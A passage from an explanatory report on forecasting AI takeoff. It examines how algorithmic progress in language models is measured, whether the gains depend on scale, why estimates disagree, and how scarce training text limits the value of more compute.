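| Moving normalisation ahead of each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | less than 1.05 |

The four design changes that separate the retro transformer from the modern one should reduce compute by a factor of 3.55 if their gains multiply, but together they reduced it by a factor of 1.33. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern transformer, multiplying the individual gains gives a factor of 21.7, while the measured gain was 7.9.

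Both failures reflect the same shortfall, a factor of about 2.7, because Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 21.7 by multiplying the individual gains by the measured gain from the LSTM to the retro transformer. The size of the shortfall also depends on how the combined gains are measured. They come from lines fitted across many model sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues used individual training curves instead, the retro-to-modern gain was 2.7 rather than 1.33, much closer to the predicted 3.55. The individual gains come from single small models, so the comparison using training curves may be fairer.

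Their explanation for the shortfall is that some components work better together. An old part in a modern design can do worse than it did in its original design, so swapping in old parts one at a time exaggerates how much each modern part contributed. For example, the optimiser Adam helps transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimisers.

Sanderson's runs hardly show the effect. Multiplying the three separate gains predicts a combined gain of 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger, and the measured gains were 3.48 and 1.80.

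The shortfall is larger when better text is included. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined seven model recipes with seven text collections, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on these combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer recipes alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, and newer text alone by a factor of 12. Multiplied together, these would give a factor of about 44, but changing both gave a factor of only about 15 over the six years, or 1.57 a year.

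Patel and Han nevertheless consider the two kinds of gain mostly independent. The sum of a recipe effect and a text effect explains 88% of the variation in their grid of benchmark scores. That does not conflict with the shortfall, because a sum can fit most of the grid and still miss the corner that combines the newest recipe with the newest text. Each combination was run only once, so some of the remaining variation is noise.

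For Davidson's model, it matters less that the gains from separate improvements don't multiply than that they depend on scale. He estimates software progress from the total fall in compute needed for a given result, which already includes any interference between improvements. A forecast that multiplied the reported gains from a list of expected inventions would be too high.

### How much past progress came from larger training runs

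With these measurements, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct how far algorithms had improved over the LSTM by 2023. They extend the fitted lines to the compute levels of that year and multiply three factors:

- 352 for the change from LSTMs to transformers that follow Kaplan's advice
- 3.7 for the better balance between model size and text
- 2.6 for everything else they count, which is the assumed 2 for mixture of experts and the measured 1.33 for the newer components

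The product of the factors is about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, their shares of the reconstructed gain are calculated in logarithms. The transformer accounts for 72% and the rebalancing for 16%, so these two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the gain. At 10^16 FLOP, the total reconstructed gain is only about 20.

The 88% is a share of only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues included. They left out better tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, and better training text, because they considered the published estimates (1.68 times and up to 3 times) too uncertain. Adding both at face value would lower scale's share to about 74%. The total gain would still be somewhat less than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated from historical records.

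The total is very uncertain because a small change in slope has a large effect far from the measured compute. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, with the losses measured at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. According to Forethought, an earlier version of the paper extrapolated to 2025 and arrived at 21,400, but only 155 with compute held at 10^18 FLOP throughout. The first figure implies that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 7 months, and the second that it doubles every 13 months.

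### Progress relative to which algorithm

A February 2026 blog post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives a simple example of how an advantage that grows with scale affects measured progress. Suppose developers switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only trained larger models until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times greater at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, an analyst using LSTMs as the baseline would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, even though nobody had invented anything after 2018.

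Gundlach and colleagues calculate a case closer to the historical record, a series of modern transformers with mixture of experts whose training compute grows at the historical rate of about 4.1 times a year. The models' algorithmic advantage grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at a factor of two when measured against ordinary transformers, and both measurements are correct.

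A forecaster can use any reference, as long as they use it throughout. Effective compute grows faster when counted in LSTM operations, but the AI at the end of the forecast also requires far more of them. Mixing references causes errors. For example, applying a rate of progress measured against LSTMs to a requirement counted in transformer operations overstates progress. Davidson counts his requirement in transformer operations, but his rate comes from image recognition, where researchers measured how much less compute it took to match a fixed result from 2012. According to the external reviewer, that method understates progress because it measures algorithms on an easy task at a small scale, where a steeper line has made little difference yet.

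### How far the experiments reach

All the models in these experiments are tiny. Gundlach's largest transformer has 29 million parameters, and Chinchilla, a 2022 model, has about 2,400 times as many. Epoch AI's main complaint about the earlier version of Gundlach's paper, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is that it extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. Its LSTM runs ended below 10^17 FLOP, and its conclusions extended to 10^23. Epoch AI still considers scale dependence a plausible part of the explanation for fast measured progress, but is reluctant to rely so heavily on one paper. None of the 2026 responses repeats the LSTM-transformer comparison at a larger scale, which would be the most direct check.

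The LSTM line may also be too shallow, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues concede that a thorough search for good settings at every size might improve the LSTM results. In their checks, adding a second layer made the LSTMs worse, and the transformer exponent matched the 0.092 to 0.106 that another group found with the same tokeniser. Hoffmann's exponent, with a different tokeniser and different text, was 0.154, so the slope depends on more than the network's design.

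Small experiments can also understate the value of an improvement that matters mainly at large scale. Patel and Han argue that much of the work on model design since 2019 served to make large training runs possible, by preventing numerical breakdowns or saving memory. Such a change may show no gain in a run that would have worked without it. Progress would then depend even more on scale than the fitted lines suggest, and a straight line would not describe that dependence.

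The largest omission is everything outside pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, has driven much of the recent improvement, but loss on held-out text does not measure its effects. Forethought expects that reinforcement learning also works better at larger scales, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before it can be rewarded, but acknowledges that nobody has measured how the gain varies with compute. Epoch AI points out that capabilities rose over a recent year in which training compute grew little, and considers better data a more likely cause than scale-dependent algorithms.

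### Growing compute and stalled compute

The reviewer took steeper lines as a reason to expect faster progress, while Gundlach and colleagues take them as a warning that progress may slow. Both conclusions can hold because they concern different questions about what happens to compute and whether new discoveries arrive.

Take an invented record in which training compute grew by 0.5 OOMs a year and measured algorithmic quality by 0.3. Of that 0.3, new ideas supplied 0.1, and the other 0.2 was the widening advantage of one older invention over the algorithm that it replaced. The product rule carries the 0.3 forward whatever compute does. If the measured gain depends on scale, the forecast depends on whether another algorithm arrives that is as much steeper than today's as the older invention was in its time. Counted in operations of today's algorithms, effective compute then grows at these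 rates, in OOMs a year:

| Growth of training compute | Product rule | Another steeper algorithm | No steeper algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With a steeper algorithm, each OOM of compute counts as 1.4 OOMs, close to the ratio that Gundlach and colleagues measured between transformers and LSTMs. A boom in investment then produces faster growth than the product rule predicts. When compute stalls, the product rule overestimates growth with or without a steeper algorithm. Without one, it overestimates growth in every row, because it treats the effect of past scaling as a steady supply of new ideas.

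The table leaves out the jump that occurs when developers adopt a steeper algorithm. That jump could be large even with a fixed stock of chips, and it is larger the more compute developers already have. If compute stopped growing, progress could therefore still be fast, but it would depend on new discoveries.

Those discoveries may also be harder to make if compute stops growing. An algorithm that helps only in large runs looks unremarkable in small ones, so researchers may discard it. Forethought adds that larger experiments make it easier to recognise an algorithm that scales more steeply, since even a clumsy version would beat a well-tuned rival by a wide margin. If so, a lasting shortage of chips or electricity would slow both factors in Davidson's product, although his equation allows it to slow only one, and would lengthen takeoff by more than the lost compute alone implies. But Forethought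 also argues that if each new level of compute opens up a different set of possible algorithms, the past rate of discovery is a poor guide, and a halt at 10^32 FLOP might leave researchers with far more to find than a halt at 10^27.

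## Estimates of algorithmic quality from historical records

Training experiments can test only a few inventions, and only on small models. To estimate how fast algorithms have improved overall, researchers use records of models that developers have built. They cannot measure algorithmic quality directly, so they compare how much compute developers needed each year to reach the same level of performance, and treat a fall in compute as a rise in algorithmic quality. If a result took 10^20 operations in 2015 and 10^19 in 2018, algorithms improved tenfold in three years by this measure.

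Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown made an influential early estimate in 2020. As a fixed benchmark, they used the accuracy of AlexNet, the best network of 2012 at recognising objects in photographs. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they rebuilt 15 popular open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Algorithmic quality therefore doubled about every 16 months, a continuous growth rate of 52% a year, which is the figure Davidson uses for past software progress.

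The result depends on the performance target, the task and the method. Epoch AI points out that algorithms look less important when the target is easy, because an early design can reach it with a little more compute. When the target is hard, algorithms seem to explain almost everything, because an early design might need an enormous amount of compute. For English-to-French translation, Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 model, which is almost a fourfold improvement each year, compared with 1.7-fold for images. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later fitted a statistical model to image recognition and estimated that the compute needed halved every nine months.

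### Fitting a trend to 231 language models

Ho and colleagues applied the statistical method to language models. They collected results for more than 400 models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. The results measure how well each model predicts text from Wikipedia or from Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. For 231 of the models, they also had the publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text. The main analysis uses at most three models from any paper, because near-identical models from one group are not independent evidence.

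They then fitted their version of Hoffmann's scaling law, in which better methods multiply parameters and data by factors that grow at constant rates:

L = A/(N·e^(uT))^α + B/(D·e^(vT))^β

T is the number of years since a reference date, and u and v are the two growth rates. The equation leaves out the irreducible loss E because the data were too noisy to estimate it. Since compute is proportional to N times D, algorithms alone raise effective compute at the rate u + v, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every (ln 2)/(u + v) years.

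The team tried about 90 versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Algorithmic quality therefore grows at a continuous rate of 99% a year, nearly twice Davidson's estimate. Versions in which the exponents α and β change over time predicted the left-out models almost as well, so the historical data don't show whether better algorithms reduced the compute needed by the same factor at every scale.

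Ho and colleagues extend their trend from 2014 to 2023 and estimate that algorithms improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. This is the number others quote most, though later papers often attach it to 2012–2023, the span of the dataset. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive, and none of their data directly show a gain of even 10,000 times. The total is also very sensitive to the halving time. A halving time of 8.4 months over nine years gives only about 7,400, and the ends of the confidence interval give about 190 and 17 million. The conference version, published later in 2024, gives a still wider 90% confidence interval for the halving time, 2 to 22 months.

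Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period. On these figures, it contributed 6 of the 10.3 OOMs of growth in effective compute, and algorithms contributed the other 4.3. The team also calculated how much each factor reduced the models' prediction errors, averaging over the different orders of adding the factors. By this measure, larger models and datasets account for 60% to 95% of the improvement.

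The fitted formula puts the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at a surprisingly low 7.2, about a fifth of all algorithmic progress measured in logarithms, whereas Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of their reconstructed gain to it. The difference probably arises because the formula treats the transformer as a fixed percentage cut in loss at every scale. If the transformer's advantage actually grew with the size of training runs, that growth would appear in the fit as steady yearly progress in algorithms generally.

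### When compute and algorithms rise together

Larger models and better methods arrived together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Suppose that each year's leading model uses 0.5 OOMs more compute than the last and scores 5 points higher on a test. The score rises by p points for each OOM of compute and by q points a year from better algorithms. All that the record reveals is that 0.5p + q = 5, and many pairs of values satisfy this:

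| Points per OOM of compute (p) | Points per year from algorithms (q) | Implied yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | none |
| 8 | 1 | 1.3-fold |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.2-fold |
| 2.5 | 3.75 | 32-fold |

Every row fits perfectly, and more years of the same pattern would not help to choose between them. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

Only models that depart from the trend can separate the two effects. Suppose somebody in 2020 trains a model with only as much compute as the 2017 leader used, and it scores 7.5 points higher. Compute is equal, so algorithms must have added 2.5 points a year, as in the third row. But this assumes that the small model used methods as good as those of the 2020 leader. Algorithms at the frontier improved faster than the third row implies if the model came from a university group with worse methods, and more slowly if it came from a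 company that needed little compute because its methods were better.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the 2024 estimate's formula makes algorithmic quality depend only on the date. In any given year, some developers have better methods than others, and developers choose the size of a training run after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. For a simplified formula that contains only the data term, Whitfill proves that the fit underestimates progress if developers with better methods than their contemporaries also tend to use more data, and generally overestimates it if they tend to use less.

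The bias can be large. Whitfill ran simulations with the real dates and dataset sizes and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The fitted rate was only 16.5% when the correlation between data and algorithmic quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These numbers depend on an assumption about how much methods differ between developers, which nobody knows.

Whitfill makes a first guess at the actual bias from the exponent β. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put β at about 0.37, but the fit to the historical record gives about 0.04. The formula divides by β to get the rate of progress, so a β nine times too small would make the rate about nine times too high. Others describe this as a correction of about one order of magnitude, but the effect on the total gain is much larger because the correction applies to the growth rate. A growth rate nine times lower would turn the 22,000-fold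 gain into a threefold one.

A threefold gain is hard to believe, because the modern transformer beat the LSTM by more than that even in tiny training runs. The experimental exponent of 0.37 also applies only to the part of the loss above E, while the historical fit leaves E out and describes the whole loss. Extra data reduces the whole loss by a smaller percentage, so the historical exponent would be lower even without any bias. The yearly trend would shrink in the same proportion, leaving the estimated rate of progress about the same. Whitfill acknowledges that the two exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection. The objection is still serious, and a co-author of the 2024 paper, writing for Epoch AI, calls it potentially devastating. But it widens the uncertainty in both directions, and the factor of nine is too weakly supported to use as a correction.

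The remedy is to use information from outside the historical record. Experimenters can set compute and algorithms themselves, or analysts can look for events that changed how much compute developers had for reasons unrelated to their algorithms. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* instead takes the effect of compute from American industry statistics. Payroll accounts for about 80% of research organisations' value added, so if markets are competitive, computing capital should have an exponent of 0.2 in the production function. With that value fixed in advance, the model roughly tracks decades of patents, papers and benchmark results. However, it describes the output of the whole research field and does not estimate how much compute better algorithms save.

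### Newer estimates from benchmarks

For language models, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get the effect of compute from families of models that share a training recipe. They first had to solve a different problem, which is that most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. A model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, more on easier benchmarks and less on harder ones. They then write:

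capability = k · ln(training compute) + b

Here b stands for algorithmic quality. Within a family of models, b is constant, so the slope of capability against compute gives k. Three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models each, gave an average k of 0.168. Fixing k at this value gives b for the other models, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, so a little over half of the improvement would have happened with compute held constant.

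Small errors in k change the estimate a lot because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The first two Llama families have a k of 0.18 and 0.20, which imply fivefold and fourfold progress a year. Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which implies about twentyfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to discard it. Their full range runs from 1 to 50. They also assume that k never changes, which rules out improvements that make scaling steeper.

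*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a higher figure. It returns to the simple method of fixing a target. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, it fits a line through the first model to reach that score and each later model that did so with less compute than any before it. The median fall in compute across these scores is 16-fold a year for models released from 2023 to 2025. A weighted average gives 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60.

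The higher number depends heavily on one threshold, a score of 45, for which the compute required fell 30,000-fold a year. Leaving that threshold out lowers the weighted average from 57 to about 25. The trend line for that threshold starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with roughly a tenth as much, a difference too large to attribute to a week of algorithmic progress. Even without Grok 3, the line falls more than 3,000-fold a year, because it covers only a few months and a handful of models. MIRI settles on an overall estimate of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

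At the other extreme, Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, or a halving every nine months. Epoch AI reviewed most of these estimates, and its best guess is 10-fold a year, including progress in post-training (the training stages that follow text prediction).

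| Estimate | Period | Target | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy on photographs | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text | 2.7-fold |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 2019–2026 | GPT-2's loss | 2.5-fold |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | to 2025 | Combined benchmark scale | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
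| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Index of ten benchmarks, catch-up only | 16- to 60-fold |
| Epoch AI | recent years | Capability generally, a judgement | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread comes from the difference between reaching a capability first and catching up with someone who already has it. A takeoff forecast depends on how far better algorithms extend the frontier. Nobody can observe this directly, because it depends on how much compute an old algorithm would have needed to match today's best models, and no one has run the old algorithm at that scale. The historical record shows catching up, but the later developer has the advantage of knowing that the goal is possible. It may also know how the first developer got there, and it can train on the first model's output (distillation). Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's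 capabilities while using 3% of its training compute.

Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it requires a more capable model to copy from, so it does little to extend the frontier. The Rosetta Stone estimate leaves out models known to be distilled. MIRI includes them because it expects that developers catching up will normally have existing models to learn from. Including them is reasonable for forecasting how quickly a capability spreads, but it makes the 16- to 60-fold range a poor input for Davidson's equation. Any compute the first developer wasted also inflates catch-up rates. If it used ten times the compute it needed, a rival that used identical methods without the waste would appear to have improved algorithms tenfold.

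Post-training hardly affects the estimates based on loss, which is partly why they are lower than those based on benchmarks. Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, at roughly tenfold on science and mathematics benchmarks. Part of that gain comes from shifting compute, since these models use less in training but more when they run. Commenters on MIRI's post add that developers increasingly tune their models to popular benchmarks, and that test questions leak into training text. Both would make progress look faster than it is. The GPT-2 figure probably understates progress, because its target is easy and small in scale.

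Estimates that seem to agree may also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, with halving times of about 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first is the fit to 231 language models, and the second is an informal guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The third is based on the falling price of running models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. A method that makes a model cheaper to run does not necessarily make it cheaper to train, so the third estimate is weak evidence for the first.

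The language-model estimates also count better training text as better algorithms. Ho and colleagues say that their formula cannot distinguish the two, and in Patel and Han's training runs, newer text saved more compute than newer training recipes. Epoch AI suspects that data accounts for most of the measured progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10-fold a year, that implies a nearly millionfold improvement, which is hard to explain by the modest differences in their design.

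Hernandez and Brown's estimate includes no gain from better data, because all their models learned from the same photographs. Davidson's 52% therefore describes algorithms in the narrow sense, and replacing it with a rate from language models would count better data as algorithmic progress in his forecast. His forecast of software growth is proportional to past growth in quality divided by past growth in research. With 99% in place of 52%, and research growth unchanged, software would improve by about 59% a year after wake-up instead of 31%. The simple calculation without automation would then give a takeoff of about six years instead of eight, and a sixfold yearly gain would bring it below five.

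Research on language models has probably grown faster than the 20% a year he assumes, which would offset some of this. The calculation also treats the entire gain as a result of research effort. If some of the gain came from better text, a forecaster who uses the higher rate is assuming that more research will keep improving the text at the same pace.

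## Data as a missing input

Under Davidson's rule, a hundredfold rise in compute counts as two OOMs whether or not the developer has new text to train on. The scaling law has a separate term for text, so a forecaster can use it to calculate how much difference new text makes.

### A hundred times the compute, the same text

The calculation needs the law's constants, and the ones that Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph, and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the published constants worse. The corrected version is:

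L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original constants implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20. The corrected constants also give about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed Hoffmann's advice on how to split compute between model size and training text.

Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, has a loss of 1.974, of which limited model size accounts for 0.0815 and limited text for 0.0752. With the original, mistaken constants, the text term would be 0.142, nearly twice as high. As compute grows, a developer with plentiful text does best to expand the model and the text about equally. If the text stays at 1.4 trillion tokens and the model reads it once, all the extra compute has to go into a larger model.

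| Growth in compute | Loss if text grows too | Loss with fixed text | Growth in compute that gives the same loss if text grows too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.921 | 1.929 | 7 times |
| 100 times | 1.886 | 1.909 | 20 times |
| 10,000 times | 1.848 | 1.896 | 48 times |
| Unlimited | 1.817 | 1.892 | 62 times |

At first the shortage is fairly mild. The first hundredfold rise in compute lowers the loss by 0.065 with fixed text and by 0.088 with growing text, so the developer still gets about three quarters of the benefit. The next hundredfold rise lowers the loss by 0.013 with fixed text and by 0.039 with growing text, so the developer gets only a third of the benefit. Even unlimited compute spent on the original text leaves the loss slightly higher than a hundredfold rise in compute with ten times the text.

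The last column converts this into orders of magnitude (OOMs), the unit used in takeoff forecasts. If the amount of text is fixed, adding any amount of compute helps no more than a 62-fold increase would under normal conditions, which is 1.8 OOMs. Davidson's best guess for the effective FLOP gap is 4 OOMs.

This calculation probably overstates the gain from more compute. After a hundredfold rise in compute, the model has only 0.2 tokens per parameter, and the formula fits badly in that region. Besiroglu and colleagues left five training runs out of their main fit because the losses were far higher than those of other models with similar compute, and all five had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Because the formula adds its terms, it also predicts that a given shortage of text raises loss by the same amount in large and small models, but Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained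 Language Model Pretraining*, found that the increase grew with model size in their training runs. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that the model reads each token only once, but developers can repeat their text.

### When compute alone is a fair summary

A forecast can use compute alone to represent both compute and data if developers can always expand their training text in proportion to the square root of compute, at negligible cost. In the simple version of Davidson's takeoff, without automation, about three of the four orders of magnitude come from physical compute and the rest from software. Text would have to grow about thirtyfold to match that increase in physical compute.

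Whether the cost of data is negligible depends on how much the developer spends on compute per token. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 700 billion parameters, at 10^17 FLOP per dollar, uses $42 of compute per million tokens. Text collected from the web costs far less than that, but text written to order costs far more. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate that ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. If the wages came to $300 billion, a million tokens would cost about $3,400, roughly eighty times as much as the compute.

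A steady price like this would matter less as models grew, because the cost of text rises with D while the cost of compute rises with N times D. At constant FLOP per dollar, a model with 70 trillion parameters would use $4,200 of compute per million tokens, more than the typists cost. (Cheaper chips would lower that figure.) But the model would also need 1,400 trillion tokens, a year's work for 160 million typists. The quantity of general text available therefore matters more than its cost, since the developer could pay for that much text but couldn't get it.

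### Training experiments with scarce text

The cheapest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text for several passes, called epochs. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion unique tokens.

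They describe the declining value of repetition with this formula, where U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of epochs after the first:

effective text = U · [1 + R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four epochs therefore count as 3.7 epochs' worth of fresh text, and sixteen count as 10.5. The total cannot exceed 16, however many times the text is repeated. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also notes this ceiling. Multiplying Chinchilla's text by 16 in the worked example would raise the limit on useful compute from 1.8 OOMs to about 4.3, enough to cover Davidson's whole gap. But that assumes extra parameters keep their value however large the model grows, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that excess parameters lose value even faster than repeated text.

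Later experiments are less encouraging about plain repetition. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the formula can never predict a loss that rises with more epochs. Real models get worse after enough repetition because they start to memorise their training text, but Muennighoff's team excluded most such runs before fitting the formula.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the effect of repeating training text. They trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs, and compared each run with two others, one trained once on the same text and one trained on an equal amount of fresh text. A second epoch was worth 87% to 102% of fresh text. By about the fifth epoch, at the usual 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens were worth on average half as much as fresh ones. About a quarter of the repeated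 runs they could check did worse than a single pass through the same text.

The extra loss from repetition, compared with fresh text, followed a simple pattern:

extra loss ≈ 0.02 · z^1.07, where z = (epochs − 1) · N/U

Doubling a model's size roughly doubles the harm from repeating the same text the same number of times. When Chai and Xiong held the text fixed and varied the model size, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. This is a problem for a forecast in which models keep growing and the amount of text does not, because larger models can usefully repeat the text fewer times.

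Their fitted curves also show where more compute stops helping. With 500 million unique tokens, the lowest predicted loss comes from a model with 164 million parameters trained on them for 5.3 epochs. This takes about 43 times as much compute as the best single-epoch run. With fresh text, 26 times the compute of that run would have been enough to reach the same loss. For 100 million tokens, Muennighoff's team had found the optimum at 20 to 60 times the usual number of parameters and epochs, and about 7,000 times the compute. The two teams used different text and training settings, which may explain some of this large disagreement.

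Both teams used fairly ordinary training recipes, and a recipe designed for scarce text does better. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. With the standard recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of epochs for each. The main remedy was stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With weight decay tuned, the loss kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated floor of 3.43.

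They lowered the floor further by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Averaging three models of 300 million parameters each beat the estimated floor for a single model of any size. With unlimited models of unlimited size, the estimated result matches what the standard recipe could achieve with 5.17 times as much text. A developer doesn't have to run the whole collection afterwards, because one small model trained to imitate eight kept 83% of the benefit.

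Xu and colleagues confirm the value of weight decay, which reduced the loss of a 257-million-parameter model trained on 100 million tokens from 3.88 to 3.42. They then added a second training task, in which the model predicts the next token with some of the earlier ones hidden. This brought a further, much smaller improvement, equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text, but required extra compute for every batch.

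Compute can therefore replace some text, but only inefficiently. If repetition multiplied the effective amount of text by three, a better training recipe multiplied it by five, and the two gains combined fully and held at full scale, a fixed stock of text would act like one fifteen times as large. That is about half of what Davidson's simple takeoff requires. The estimate depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest training sets of 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens, 50,000 times as many as in Kim's main experiment. However, Kim's team predicts from its fitted curves that the gain persists with more text.

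### How much text there is

Villalobos and colleagues estimate the size of the web from the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, and the average amount of text on a page. Their figures, from the June 2024 version of the study, are in trillions of tokens, with images and video converted to an equivalent amount of text:

| Source | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 | 100–260 |
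| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including private platforms | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images | 300 | none given |
| Video | 1,350 | none given |

Much of the indexed web is junk or duplication, and filtering experiments suggest that only 10% to 40% of the deduplicated text is worth using. But developers can train on the good text more than once, which the team counts as multiplying it by three to five, giving an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens. Chai and Xiong's measurements support the lower end of that multiplier, since five epochs are worth three epochs of fresh text when each repeat is worth half as much as the first pass.

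The training sets of notable language models grew about 2.4-fold a year, while the team expects the stock of text to grow by no more than 10% a year. Training sets will most likely be as large as the stock in 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. A training run on that much text would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Developers may reach that point about a year sooner if they "overtrain", which means training a smaller, cheaper model on more text than its size calls for so that it matches the performance of a larger one.

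Social media and messaging services hold roughly two quadrillion more tokens of private text, but at the historical growth rate these would postpone the crossing by only a year and a half. Using this text would also violate users' privacy, and no single developer has access to all of it. Computer code is a more practical supplement. Muennighoff's team found that mixing in Python code could double the effective amount of text, even for tasks in ordinary language.

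If the trend had continued from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, the largest training sets of 2026 would hold nearly 60 trillion, about a fifth of the effective stock. Whether they do is hard to tell, because developers of leading models had stopped reporting training set sizes by 2024. The shortage seems to have started before the stock ran out. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), limits on the quantity and quality of text are already reducing the gains from larger pre-training runs. Forethought thinks progress kept its pace in 2025 because developers turned to reinforcement learning.

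Developers have changed what data they buy. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. Data-labelling companies such as Scale AI have moved from crowd workers to qualified specialists, and start-ups such as Mechanize turn real software into reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. The cost of this material is largely skilled people's time, which doesn't get cheaper when chips do, so a forecaster cannot assume that the cost will fall as FLOP per dollar rises.

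### Polluted text and lawsuits

In a 2023 review of Davidson's forecast, published with Davidson's encouragement, a critic argued that training data might get worse. AI-written text was spreading across the web, and even people hired to label data were using chatbots. Authors and picture agencies were suing developers for copyright infringement. Newspapers were withdrawing their articles, and powerful professions, especially American medicine, might refuse to let developers train on their work. The critic expected these obstacles to delay automation by years or exclude whole sectors from it.

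Davidson broadly agreed with the argument about data, but thought that AI-generated text might be better than random text from the internet. The critic replied that each example would have to be accurate and the overall mix of examples realistic.

The second condition is the one behind model collapse, the decline in quality when models train on the output of earlier models. Suppose a fact appears once in a million sentences, and a model has learned to reproduce it at exactly that rate. If the model writes a million sentences to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. In that case, neither the successor nor any later model trained only on its output can learn it. The process therefore loses rare material while keeping what is common. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments that found this effect, and others in which mixing human text with the generated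 text reduced it.

Model collapse is therefore a weaker threat than it sounds for the web as a whole. Generated pages add to human writing without deleting it, and developers still have archives from before chatbots existed. Generated pages mostly make new text harder to use, and new text was only a small part of the supply.

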